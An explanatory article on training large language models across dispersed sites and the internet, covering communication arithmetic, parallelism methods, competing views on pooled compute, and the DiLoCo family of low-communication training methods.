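# Training large AI models over the internet: asynchronous methods, gradient compression and the limits of pooled compute

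## Why large models are normally trained in one tightly connected cluster

A large language model predicts text using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, the developer runs text from an enormous collection through the model, measures how wrong its predictions are, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this hundreds of thousands of times. Developers normally do all of this on thousands of processors inside one data centre, because the processors have to exchange a great deal of data after each adjustment. Dispersed training spreads the same work across distant sites. One company may connect several of its own large sites with high-capacity links, or many owners may pool their machines over the ordinary internet.

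Both forms have practical motives. Large companies struggle to find enough electricity in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) put the largest runs of that time well above 100 megawatts and cited projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Start-ups and volunteers hope that pooling will let them build open models without a giant's budget. The question also matters to regulators, because many proposals for monitoring AI assume that a big training run needs a big, visible building. Whether it needs one depends largely on how much data the processors must exchange and how fast a given link can carry it. One can work out both with fairly simple arithmetic.

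### One training step

Developers feed text into the model in batches of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a free online book from the AI company Hugging Face, divides the processing of each batch into three stages. In the forward pass, the tokens go through the model layer by layer. Each layer multiplies its input by large tables of parameters and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The last layer predicts every next token, and comparing these predictions with the actual text gives an error. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse to calculate the gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would reduce the error on this batch. Finally, a rule called the optimiser uses the gradient to update the parameters. Adam, a common optimiser, also keeps two running averages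 for every parameter to smooth out noise between batches.

Recent models use batches of roughly 4 to 60 million tokens. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient and means fewer steps for the same text, but past a certain size, the extra computation adds accuracy that hardly improves the model. A long run therefore needs a great many steps, even on a slow network where fewer, larger steps would be easier.

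DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a good example because the company published so much about it. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. For nearly all of the run, each batch held 15,360 sequences of about 4,000 tokens, or 63 million tokens, so training took about 235,000 steps. DeepSeek used 2,048 GPUs, the chips that do almost all the arithmetic in AI. A follow-up paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), reports a measured 19.9 seconds per step on that cluster. At this pace the whole run takes about 54 days.

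The amount of arithmetic follows from a rule of thumb. Researchers count it in FLOP, single operations on real numbers. In the forward pass each token meets each parameter once, at a cost of one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass costs twice as much as the forward pass. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet. The model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, so training it took about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

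The calculation for DeepSeek-V3 needs a small correction because the model is a "mixture of experts". Each layer holds many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Only 37 billion parameters are active for a given token, so the rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But the tokens in a batch of 63 million together use all the experts, so the gradient still has 671 billion entries. The design greatly reduces arithmetic without reducing gradient traffic, which makes it awkward to train over a slow link.

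### Dividing the work between chips

The simplest way to train on many chips is data parallelism. Each worker, meaning a machine or a group of machines that trains together locally, holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient from a different share of the batch. The workers then average their gradients and all make the same update, because separate updates would make their copies diverge.

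Workers average their gradients with an operation called all-reduce, in which every worker contributes its numbers and receives the combined result. In a common version, the workers form a ring and each cuts its gradient into as many pieces as there are workers. The pieces travel round the ring, and each worker adds its own numbers to the piece it receives before passing it on, until each worker holds the finished total for one piece. The finished pieces then go round once more so that every worker has all of them. With M workers, each one sends 2 × (M − 1)/M times the size of the gradient, which is one and a half gradients for four workers and almost two for a hundred. Adding workers shortens the computation, since each has a smaller share of the batch to process, but it doesn't shorten the exchange.

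An older arrangement uses a parameter server, a single machine that stores the model, collects gradients from the workers and sends back new parameters. *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) points out that the server's network connection limits the whole system. It adds that all-reduce has no central server but works best when the machines are alike, and that a single participant with a poor connection can slow training by orders of magnitude in systems that keep all workers in step.

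Engineers can hide part of the time spent exchanging gradients. The backward pass finishes the last layer first, so the chips can start averaging that layer's gradient while they compute the earlier ones. In a good cluster, this hides most of the exchange time. It stops working once the exchange takes longer than the computation, and Hugging Face warns of problems from around 512 GPUs, where the time a signal takes to travel round the ring becomes noticeable.

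Plain data parallelism also needs a full copy of the model on every worker, which soon exceeds a single chip's memory as models grow. Training in the usual mix of number formats takes about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the parameter and 8 for Adam's two averages. A model with 7 billion parameters needs 112 gigabytes, while Nvidia's H100, a standard data-centre GPU, has 80. At the same rate, DeepSeek-V3 would need 10.7 terabytes, the memory of about 134 H100s, not counting activations. Each chip can instead store only a slice of these numbers and fetch the other slices whenever a layer needs them, but in its fullest form this method raises the traffic by half.

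The other remedies split the computation itself. Tensor parallelism divides a single multiplication between several chips. Each chip holds part of the table of parameters and computes part of the answer, and the chips must combine their parts before the next operation can begin. This happens several times in every layer, and the chips have little other work to do while they wait. Hugging Face measured a marked drop in output per chip from 8 chips to 16, and a steeper one from 16 to 32, because each machine held eight GPUs and traffic between machines used slower links. *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024) describes keeping tensor parallelism inside one eight-GPU machine as common practice. Newer Nvidia systems raise that limit by connecting up to 72 GPUs with the fastest kind of link.

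Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layers. One chip handles the first few layers and passes its activations to the chip with the next few, as on an assembly line. Chips only have to send the activations at these boundaries, which is why researchers have also tried the method over the internet. However, chips sit idle while the pipeline fills and empties. In DeepSeek's 16-stage pipeline, this idle time took up about 2 of the 19.9 seconds in each step.

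DeepSeek also spread the experts of each layer over 64 GPUs in eight machines, so tokens had to travel to their experts and back. Even inside one cluster with some of the best networking available, this traffic would have taken about as long as the computation, so the company's engineers wrote a scheduling method to run the two at the same time. They also avoided tensor parallelism in training because their export-version chips had weakened links.

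### Bandwidth and latency

A link's bandwidth is the amount of data it carries per second, and its latency is the delay before a message arrives, however short the message is. Averaging gradients requires one very large transfer per step, so bandwidth determines how long it takes. Tensor parallelism is sensitive to latency because it requires many smaller messages, and later work has to wait for each one.

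If a 61-layer model such as DeepSeek-V3 were split by tensor parallelism, with two exchanges per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, it would need 244 exchanges in a row. At 3 microseconds each, the delays add up to less than a thousandth of a second. At 30 milliseconds each, an ordinary delay on a home connection, they add up to more than 7 seconds, and a training step usually contains many such passes. More bandwidth would not help. Ege Erdil, quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, attributes the latency to a fixed delay at every connection along the way and, over long distances, to the speed of light, which in glass fibre is about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum.

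The table gives typical figures. The last column shows how long one link would need to send DeepSeek-V3's gradient once, at 32 bits per parameter. Network speeds are usually given in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits.

| Link | Bandwidth in one direction | Latency | Time for the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between GPUs in one machine (NVLink, H100 generation) | 3,600 Gbps | about 3 microseconds | 6 seconds |
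| Between machines in a cluster (InfiniBand), per GPU | 400 Gbps | 3 to 4 microseconds | 54 seconds |
| A whole transatlantic cable (MAREA) | 200,000 Gbps | 5 microseconds per km | 0.1 seconds, plus latency |
| Good office line | 10 Gbps | 100 milliseconds | 36 minutes |
| Home connection, upload | 0.06 Gbps | 13 to 30 milliseconds | 4.1 days |

The first two rows describe the link of a single GPU. In a real cluster, each chip sends only its own slice, and thousands of links work at once. These links are also getting faster. NVIDIA lists 900 gigabytes per second per GPU for the H100 generation, counting both directions, and 3,600 for its Rubin platform.

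Bandwidth between data centres varies enormously. An operator with its own fibre can have as much as it is willing to pay for. Without such a link, bandwidth between distant sites can fall to hundreds of megabits per second, according to *Beyond A Single AI Cluster*, a survey of the field by Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025). The office line is an example from *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI calculates that such a line could carry the gradient of a 560-million-parameter model in one second. Latency takes up a tenth of that second, and in the remaining time the line can carry 9 billion bits, or about 16 per parameter.

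The figure of 60 megabits per second (Mbps) for home connections comes from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). It looks about right for the United States, though perhaps slightly high. Speedtest's median US upload speed for February 2026 was 55.8 Mbps, according to the internet provider Ezee Fiber. SpeedOf.Me, which uses a more demanding test, reports a median of 38.5 Mbps for uploads and 143.5 Mbps for downloads, so upload speed is the tighter limit. The best home connections are much faster. AT&T Fiber customers had a median upload speed of 321 Mbps in the first half of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Highlights from Ookla’s U.S. Speedtest Connectivity Report*.

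### Ordinary data parallelism over a home connection

Epoch AI calculated what would happen if someone used ordinary data parallelism to train a model in the style of DeepSeek-V3 over home connections.

1. The run has 14.8 trillion tokens ÷ 63 million tokens per batch ≈ 235,000 updates.
2. At each update a worker moves the gradient twice, once up and once down: 2 × 671 billion parameters × 32 bits ≈ 43 trillion bits.
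3. At 60 million bits per second this takes about 716,000 seconds, or 8.3 days.
4. The whole run takes 235,000 × 8.3 days ≈ 5,300 years.

Epoch AI rounds the result to 5,000 years. The factor of two in this estimate holds for a ring all-reduce, where each worker uploads nearly two gradients' worth of data. With a parameter server, the second trip is a download, which is faster than an upload, so the total time falls towards half.

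The estimate doesn't depend on the number of workers or the speed of their chips. Ten thousand participants with infinitely fast GPUs would still need 5,000 years, because all of that time is communication. DeepSeek's cluster completes an entire step, computation included, about 36,000 times faster than a home line completes the exchange. Faster lines would cut the run to about 1,000 years at AT&T Fiber's median speed and 32 years at 10 Gbps, which is still far too long. The estimate also assumes that each participant has 10 terabytes of fast memory to hold the model, which nobody has at home. Since no one would attempt such a run, the estimate is best read as a measure of the gap between a data centre and a home.

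Epoch AI's second calculation estimates how large a model could be if each synchronisation had to finish in ten minutes. A 60 Mbps line carries 36 billion bits in that time, half for sending and half for receiving. At 32 bits per parameter, 18 billion bits each way is enough for about 560 million parameters, which Epoch AI gives as 600 million. DeepSeek-V3 is more than a thousand times larger. Ten minutes is also a lenient limit, since it is thirty times as long as one of DeepSeek's steps, and 235,000 synchronisations of that length would take four and a half years.

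### One cluster, linked data centres, pooled training

These calculations are for home connections and don't apply to every kind of dispersed training. Three settings need separate treatment.

In a single cluster, one operator runs identical chips in one place, with delays of a few microseconds between them. Kryś and colleagues give xAI's Grok 3 as an example of a model trained this way.

Linked data centres also belong to one operator, but they are spread over several sites joined by dedicated or leased high-capacity links. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across more than one data centre, Google split Gemini 2.5's training between nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two sites 1,000 km apart. Distance is a fairly mild problem here. Epoch AI puts the latency of a 4,800 km fibre network at 24 milliseconds, which hardly matters if each step takes several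 seconds and the workers only average gradients once per step. The operator needs enormous bandwidth but can buy it, and it can also choose the hardware and trust every machine.

Pooled training, as in INTELLECT-1, means training one model over the ordinary internet on hardware from many owners. The links are slow, the chips differ, and participants may drop out at any moment or send bad results, by accident or on purpose. The 5,000-year calculation is about this setting.

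Kryś and colleagues sort training runs by the number of parties and the number of places. They give no example of the fourth category, in which many parties put their machines in one place, and mark it with a question mark.

The field's terms blur these distinctions. "Distributed" used to describe any training on more than one GPU, which now covers every large model, so Kryś and colleagues want to reserve the word for runs with several sites and one coordinator, and to use "decentralised" for runs on community hardware with no central coordinator. Dong and colleagues call both kinds decentralised, and distinguish an "organizational" form from a "community-driven" one. Epoch AI applies the word even to a giant company's linked data centres. A headline about a breakthrough in decentralised training may therefore concern either a trillion-dollar company or a group of volunteers.

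"Asynchronous" and "low-communication" describe the training method, regardless of who owns the machines. In asynchronous training, a worker continues without waiting for the others, so its contribution may be based on an out-of-date copy of the model. In low-communication training, workers exchange less data than ordinary data parallelism requires. A method can have either property without the other, though people often confuse the two. The workers in INTELLECT-1 computed independently for about 38 minutes and then stopped for about 7 minutes to synchronise, so the run was low-communication but fully synchronous. A parameter server that accepts a full gradient from each worker whenever it arrives is asynchronous but doesn't reduce traffic.

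### What a method can reduce

Over a whole run, the time lost to communication is roughly the number of exchanges times the duration of each, plus the time spent waiting for slower workers, minus whatever part of this time overlaps with computation. A better method has to make exchanges fewer or shorter, reduce the waiting, or increase the overlap.

A training run can reduce how often its workers communicate. If they exchanged results once every 500 steps, as in the small DiLoCo experiments, the 5,300 years would shrink to just under eleven. Sending 4 bits per parameter instead of 32 would cut that further, to sixteen months. These figures cover only traffic, and both savings change the training process in ways that may make the model somewhat worse.

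The third saving is to reduce how long workers wait. Overlapping an exchange with computation can hide only as much time as the computation lasts, so it barely helps when an 8-day transfer follows a 20-second step. It helps much more once the other two savings are in place. INTELLECT-1 had 38 minutes of computation to cover 7 minutes of synchronisation, so a good schedule could in principle hide nearly all of the transfer. Overlap does not help when one worker is late, and the others must then either wait or continue without its contribution.

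## Three views of how far dispersed training can go

Nearly everyone who follows the field accepts that these savings are possible, but they disagree about who will benefit. Some start-ups and investors expect pooled training to grow to rival the largest AI laboratories. Epoch AI thinks the engineering could work even for the largest models, but doubts that any pool will have enough chips this decade. Google DeepMind, which developed several of the main methods, wants to use them mostly to connect large data centres and keep them running.

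### Pools as rivals to the large laboratories

The fullest case for pools comes from Alexander Long, founder of the start-up Pluralis Research. Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, took four common objections and answered them one by one. Turned into premises, the answers are:

1. Slow internet links do not make training impractically slow.
2. Small machines can train a large model if each handles a small piece of it.
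3. Pooled training can compete on cost, and cost matters less than the quality of the model.
4. A pool that pays its members can assemble more computing power than any company.

If more computing power continues to produce better models, pools could then produce the best ones.

Long cites a model with 1.3 billion parameters that researchers trained over slow 200 Mbps connections at roughly half the usual speed. Long thinks even a trillion parameters are within reach if developers make the model very deep, because adding layers to a pipeline requires more machines but doesn't increase the size of the messages between neighbouring machines. Long concedes that it isn't clear how such depth would affect the model's quality.

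Long writes that there is "no core technical blocker", which is a weaker claim than having a working method. Pluralis' *A Third Path*, an essay on the company's plans, calls splitting a model across slow links "an unsolved research challenge". Epoch AI reports that Pluralis has since trained models with about 8 billion parameters this way, so the premise looks stronger now than when Long wrote it.

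The argument about small machines mostly concerns memory. Long points out that one layer of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 takes up about 2 gigabytes. Training needs about eight times as much, or 16 gigabytes, which still fits on a good gaming card. Long is less convincing on speed. Long describes the memory of some consumer devices as only marginally slower than that of data-centre chips, but gives speeds of 400 gigabytes per second for Apple's M3 Max and 3,300 for the H100.

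Long suggests that using idle hardware could save money, since people have already paid for laptops and gaming cards that do nothing for much of the day. Scattered machines also need no cooling plant, which Long puts at about 40% of a data centre's operating costs, and they can use power sources too small for a data centre, such as landfill gas. But Long doesn't insist that pools will be cheaper. Customers can switch models easily and prefer the best one, so a developer with the best model could recover a high training cost from its many users. The whole case therefore depends on the pool's size, because a pool smaller than its competitors' clusters has no better model to offer, and then its costs matter.

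Long admits that volunteers won't supply enough machines. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers for medical research, peaked at less than a hundredth of the computing power that Meta planned to buy in a single year. *GPT@home*, published by Gensyn, a company that builds a network for pooled training, makes the same point about volunteers, who bear all the costs. Bitcoin is a more encouraging example because its protocol pays people to contribute machines, which drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022. Those machines can't train a model, so the comparison only shows how much equipment a protocol can attract when it pays well. Long also expects small pools to be useful, for example for adapting existing models to special purposes, so that they can grow before anyone attempts a very large run.

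In practice, pools have relied on much more than idle home computers. Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, which describes the company's training system, lists home GPUs alongside machines from major cloud providers and GPU marketplaces. Covenant AI, another start-up, expected each participant in its 72-billion-parameter run to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, which hardly anyone has sitting idle at home.

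#### Open access and concentrated power

Supporters of pools want wider participation as well as cheap computing power. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the need for expensive, tightly connected clusters leaves the largest models to organisations that can afford them. Pooling would let many people contribute cheaper machines. Earlier pools admitted only approved participants, so Covenant AI made its run permissionless, meaning that anyone who met the technical requirements could join. The paper mainly aims to show that such a run can work, but Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, hopes that institutions worldwide will use its platform for pretraining, according to TAO Daily's *Sam Discusses Covenant’s Decentralized AI Stack on Hash Rate Pod*.

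Pluralis says there is no open-source AI today. Anyone can download Meta's Llama models, but outsiders can't see the training data, change the training code or help to train the next version. They depend on a rich company continuing to give its models away. Jake Brukhman, who runs the investment firm CoinFund, doubts that companies will do so for long. In Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), he argues that a model costs enormous sums to build and almost nothing to copy, so companies that release theirs are subsidising everyone else. The article cites three consecutive closed models from Alibaba as a sign that this subsidy is ending. A pool could instead pay its contributors a share of what the model earns.

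However, a model that anyone can copy earns little, whoever trained it. Buteau describes Pluralis' answer as letting many people own part of the system without releasing the finished model for free. People could contribute to such a model but not download it and run it independently. Covenant AI released its model under a permissive licence, which gives people access but doesn't solve the problem of income.

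The argument about power is simpler. Gensyn warns that rising costs will leave control of AI with one or two companies. Brukhman adds that governments can sanction or seize a data centre but not a network of millions of laptops, phones and servers. Stephanie reports in *CoinFund founder says Anthropic order proves AI control risk* that Brukhman saw support for this in June 2026, when Anthropic suspended access to models under a US directive.

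Control can remain centralized even when the machines are dispersed. In April 2026, Covenant AI left Bittensor, the blockchain network on which it had coordinated its run. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Dare accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of still controlling the network and of cutting off token payments to Covenant's projects. Steeves responded without addressing the accusations. Dare is a party to the dispute, but if the account is accurate, one person could cut off the income of a project with participants across the internet.

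Brukhman also argues that sceptics called pooled training impossible, then too expensive, then too small, and were wrong each time. The Fair Observer article gives no figures for the claim that pools have become cheaper than data centres. It cites Epoch AI's finding that pooled runs are growing about four times as fast as frontier runs, but leaves out its conclusion that pooled runs probably won't catch up this decade. The article also compares pools to the personal computers that displaced mainframes, but personal computers succeeded by doing separate jobs for separate people, while the machines in a pool have to work together on one job.

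Most people who make this case would profit if it proved right. Long, Dare and Gensyn are building businesses on it. CoinFund financed Pluralis in 2024 and co-led its next funding round, according to *Our Investment in Pluralis* (Brukhman, Braathen and Sharma). CoinFund's *Around the Block* also lists Gensyn and Prime Intellect among the firm's portfolio companies. Fortune (2025) described the investors in Pluralis as willing to bet on Long "even if it’s a longshot". Epoch AI places Nous Research, which has built a network called Psyche and used it to train a 40-billion-parameter model, in the same group of companies.

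Some supporters instead want institutions in different countries to train shared models while keeping their data at home. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, is building Project Tapestry for this purpose. AI Alliance's *Frontier · Sovereign AI* reports a first result in September 2026, when four sites in three countries trained models by exchanging only the models' parameters. In AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, its chief science adviser, Yann LeCun, argues that infrastructure tends to become open over time and that no single laboratory can or should train the world's foundation models alone. Governments and universities might contribute chips for such reasons even if the pay were poor.

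### Epoch AI: feasible, but short of chips

In the Epoch AI article that contains the 5,000-year calculation, Jaime Sevilla is nonetheless optimistic about bandwidth. He points out that INTELLECT-1 reduced traffic with only two basic methods, exchanging results every 100 steps and sending 8 bits per number. Sending 4 bits, and only a quarter of the numbers, would cut the traffic by a factor of eight, so the same links could serve a model eight times as large. Developers usually increase the amount of training text in proportion to the number of parameters, so training this model would take 64 times as much compute. Overlapping more of the communication with computation could double the model's size again, which would quadruple the compute.

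Together these steps allow 256 times the compute of INTELLECT-1. Epoch AI estimates that frontier runs used about 1,000 times the compute of the largest pooled runs of that time, so the worked example doesn't quite reach the frontier. Sevilla is confident about closing the rest of the gap because developers have yet to combine many methods or try them at scale, though Sevilla expects some of them to fail. "Feasible at frontier scale" is therefore a judgement about future engineering progress. Sevilla also thinks that enough engineering effort can make unreliable machines and untrustworthy participants manageable.

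Sevilla sees getting the chips as the harder problem. Plenty exist, and many may be idle, but a pool can only use those whose owners choose to join. Sevilla estimates how many might join by looking at Folding@home and Bitcoin, as Long does, but reaches a much more cautious answer. Long measures Bitcoin by its electricity use and finds it far larger than any company's AI cluster. Sevilla measures it by the cost of its equipment, about $30 billion, which would pay for roughly one gigawatt-scale AI data centre. Sevilla's measure seems fairer, because AI chips cost far more per watt than mining machines, and a pool has to attract people who can afford them.

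Large companies could supply the missing compute, but Epoch AI thinks they are unlikely to train over the internet when they can afford more efficient data centres. Even a pool with as much compute as a frontier developer would probably produce a weaker model, because communicating less reduces quality. Sevilla still expects pools to matter, since they could produce open models that are not far behind the frontier.

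Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes a similar position in *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026). He writes that dispersed training could move the frontier from a few companies to a larger federation, but only if it catches up. Covenant-72B used perhaps 160 chips at a time, while frontier models use tens or hundreds of thousands. Clark can imagine people running pool-trained models on their own devices and proprietary models in the cloud. Anthropic is one of the companies the pools hope to challenge, but groups sympathetic to decentralisation see the same gap. The Decentralization Research Center concluded in October 2026 that training at the frontier remained concentrated, and that alternatives to concentrated AI don't depend on matching its scale.

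Epoch AI has no training network to sell, but much of its work is measuring compute, which may incline it to treat compute as the deciding factor. Sevilla did consult people from the other camps, including Arthur Douillard of Google DeepMind and Eugene Belilovsky, a co-author of *Covenant-72B*.

### Google DeepMind: a tool for large operators

Google DeepMind's researchers start from a problem inside large clusters, where one failure can stop thousands of chips that work in step. Gensyn notes that Meta's Llama 3.1 run had more than 400 unexpected interruptions, or about eight a day. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, expects the problem to grow as clusters get larger, and proposes dividing the chips into groups that exchange results without waiting for one another, so that the others continue when one fails.

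This arrangement has other uses for a company with many data centres. The groups can be far apart, because existing internet connections between data centres can supply enough bandwidth. They can also contain different generations of chips. New chips don't arrive everywhere at once, and an operator that can combine them with older ones gets more compute for a single run and can use its hardware for longer. Douillard also mentions "stranded" resources, meaning unused chips in the wrong place to join an ordinary run.

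This is the idle-hardware argument applied to a single owner. Google doesn't have to persuade strangers to join, pay them or check whether they are cheating. It is interested because it designs its own AI chips and has a great many of them to keep busy. Brukhman counts DeepMind's work as a sign that decentralised training is winning. It supports the claim that the methods work, but they won't necessarily narrow the gap if they also make the largest companies' training more efficient.

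Epoch AI says that Meta, like DeepMind, has done significant research on dispersed training, and that a main motive is to reuse older hardware and tolerate faults. It also says Microsoft and Google are building linked data centres on a gigawatt scale. OpenAI used several sites for GPT-4.5, but that doesn't imply it used methods like DeepMind's.

### Where the views part

The first disagreement is about how much quality a model loses when its workers communicate less, and how much that loss grows as workers are added. Lidin and colleagues suggest that methods like theirs can scale to the largest training tasks. Epoch AI is more cautious, and roughly extrapolates that training with 10,000 workers would take six times as much compute to reach the same result. A company linking eight large sites would avoid most of that extra compute, but a pool of home computers would need all of it. The size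 of each worker may therefore matter as much as the size of the pool.

Everyone has to deal with unreliable workers. DeepMind has to handle chips that break or run at different speeds, while a pool also has to guard against participants who cheat. Gensyn recalls that some people cheated even in SETI@home, where unpaid volunteers searched for extraterrestrial life. SETI@home's tasks were independent of one another, whereas in training every accepted result changes the model that all the other participants use. Long's plan to pay contributors would attract more machines but also give their owners more reason to cheat.

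Reinforcement learning could improve the prospects of pools. In this form of training, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Scattered machines can generate the attempts using a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they spend less time waiting for updates. Long wrote before this kind of training became prominent, and Douillard's article concentrates on pretraining. Epoch AI sees room for much larger pooled runs of this type, but reports that Prime Intellect, which ran the largest one so far, used a centralised cluster for the larger run that followed. How much reinforcement learning helps pools depends on how much of a frontier model's training consists of generating attempts, and on whether the machines that update the model can be scattered too.

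The three views disagree most sharply about who can assemble the chips and why their owners would take part. Google can assign its own chips, but a pool has to offer owners something in return, and anyone with data-centre chips can compare that offer with the rent they would earn elsewhere. A pool that plans to pay contributors from the finished model's earnings has to stop people from copying the model freely. If it pays in tokens, contributors share the risk that the tokens lose value, as Bittensor's token did when it fell by 15% within two hours after Covenant AI announced it was leaving.

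## Synchronising less often, and what each added worker costs

Start-ups, sceptics and Google all rely on letting each worker train alone for a while and merging the results only now and then. With a handful of large workers, this greatly reduces traffic with very little loss of quality. The loss is considerably larger with hundreds of small workers, and nobody has measured how much larger for a large model.

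### From local SGD to DiLoCo

The simplest optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), multiplies the gradient by a small number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameters. In local SGD, each worker takes several such steps on its own copy of the model before the workers average their copies. Researchers have invented this method several times, and *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) lists versions going back to 1993. The best known is federated averaging, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues published in 2017 for training on data that has to stay on people's own devices. Later researchers treated the average change in the workers' copies as if it were a gradient and applied a second optimiser to it, instead of adopting the average of the copies directly.

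Workers in most of these experiments synchronised at least every 20 steps, which is still far too often for a slow link. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind stretched the interval to 500 steps with a method they named DiLoCo, for "distributed low-communication" training. In the formulas below, θ stands for the parameters of the shared model, M for the number of workers and H for the number of inner steps. One round goes like this:

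1. Each worker m copies the shared model: θₘ = θ.
2. It takes H inner steps on its own data with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the parameters slightly at every step.
3. It subtracts its new parameters from the old ones to get its pseudo-gradient: Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The workers average their pseudo-gradients with an all-reduce: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M.
5. Every worker makes the same outer step: b ← μb + Δ, then θ ← θ − η(Δ + μb).

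The outer step uses Nesterov momentum. Here b is a fading sum of past pseudo-gradients, so steps grow larger in directions that keep recurring. μ sets how slowly the sum fades, and η sets the step size. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) reports good results with μ = 0.9 and η = 0.7. Workers communicate only in step 4 and don't share Adam's running averages. With plain SGD as the outer optimiser, the method is federated averaging. With SGD as the inner optimiser and H = 1, it is ordinary data parallelism.

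Suppose a model has a single parameter with a shared value of 10, and b starts at 0. After their inner steps, worker A has reached 8 and worker B 9. Their pseudo-gradients are 2 and 1, which average 1.5, so b becomes 1.5. The outer step subtracts 0.7 × (1.5 + 0.9 × 1.5) = 1.995, and the new shared value is 8.005. Simple averaging would have given 8.5. Momentum moves the value further, which helps if the next round continues in the same direction.

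Suppose instead that in the second round A moves down from 8.005 to 7.005 while B moves up to 9.005. The pseudo-gradients are 1 and −1, so they cancel. The fading sum is now 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, so the outer step subtracts 0.7 × 0.9 × 1.35 ≈ 0.85 and the shared value becomes about 7.15. All of that movement came from the first round, and the workers' full second round of computation contributed nothing to this parameter. Some of this cancelling is useful because it removes noise, but it also shows how adding workers can waste computation.

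There is little theory on how much they waste. Charles and colleagues point out that the pseudo-gradient is generally not the gradient of any function, so the case for DiLoCo rests on experiments.

### Eight workers, 500 steps apart

Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on models of 60 to 400 million parameters, trained on C4, a public collection of web text. In the main experiment, they trained a 150-million-parameter model normally for 24,000 steps. Eight workers then continued for 64,000 steps each, synchronising every 500 steps, or 128 times in total. The table compares the result with three other ways to continue training. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

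| Method | Compute | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1 | 1 | 16.23 |
| Data parallelism, batch eight times as large | 8 | 1 | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight workers | 8 | 1 | 15.02 |
| One worker, eight times as many steps | 8 | 8 | 14.72 |

DiLoCo became famous for beating data parallelism with the same compute and one five-hundredth of the communication. But a single worker taking eight times as many steps, also with the same compute, did better still. The data-parallel baseline was rather weak, evidently because its batch, eight times as large, was not a very efficient use of compute on such a small model.

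The method worked about as well when each worker trained on a different kind of text, and perplexity rose by only 2.9% when the interval between synchronisations grew from 50 steps to 1,000.

Prime Intellect repeated the experiment in *OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024) and published the code. Eight workers reached a perplexity of 13.73, against 13.68 for data parallelism with the same compute. This time DiLoCo started from scratch, and it caught up with data parallelism only at the very end of the 88,000 steps. Halfway through, eight workers were well behind, and four would have been a better use of the chips. Jaghouar and colleagues concluded that eight workers don't yet match the compute efficiency of data parallelism in shorter runs, because adding workers doesn't speed up early training the way adding data-parallel chips does.

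They also trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on four machines in Canada, Finland and two US states, over links of 127 to 935 Mbps. The machines synchronised every 500 steps. Each trained alone for about 67.5 minutes, and the exchange then took 5 minutes, or 6.9% of the time. In the team's comparison, this interval gave a perplexity of 11.14, against 10.52 for data parallelism. Synchronising every 125 steps improved it to 10.76, but over the same links it would have raised the time lost to communication to about 23%. The longer interval probably hurt the larger model because its batch was four times as large, so each worker read four times as much text in the 500 steps between exchanges.

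### Sending the model in pieces

DiLoCo greatly reduces the total amount of data sent, but at each synchronisation the workers still send the whole model at once and wait for it to arrive. A link might sit idle for an hour and then be overloaded for five minutes. It has to be fast enough for the largest burst even though its average load is low, so operators pay for capacity that is unused most of the time.

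*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) reduced both. It divided the model into fragments of three layers and staggered their exchanges, so that each fragment still trains for H steps between exchanges but only one is sent at a time. Workers continue training while a fragment is in transit. When the merged version arrives, each worker can average it with its own version, which has changed in the meantime. The workers also send only 4 bits per number.

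For example, take a model with 10 billion parameters, steps of 10 seconds and an exchange every 100 steps. At 4 bits per parameter, each worker has to send 40 gigabits every 1,000 seconds, counting one direction only. Sending the whole model within one step requires a 4 Gbps link. If the model is split into eight fragments that are sent at different times, each fragment is 5 gigabits and 0.5 Gbps is enough. If each fragment can take five steps to arrive, the link needs only 0.1 Gbps. In all three cases, the worker sends the same total amount of data, an average of 0.04 Gbps.

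Douillard and colleagues tested the full method by training a 1-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens. It reached the same loss as data parallelism, 2.45, while cutting the data exchanged by a factor of 400, from 4,418 terabytes to 11. Workers sent three of the model's 24 layers at a time, so peak bandwidth was one-eighth of what sending the whole model at once would require. Overlapping communication with up to ten training steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%, but the team recommends no more than five because longer overlaps save little further time.

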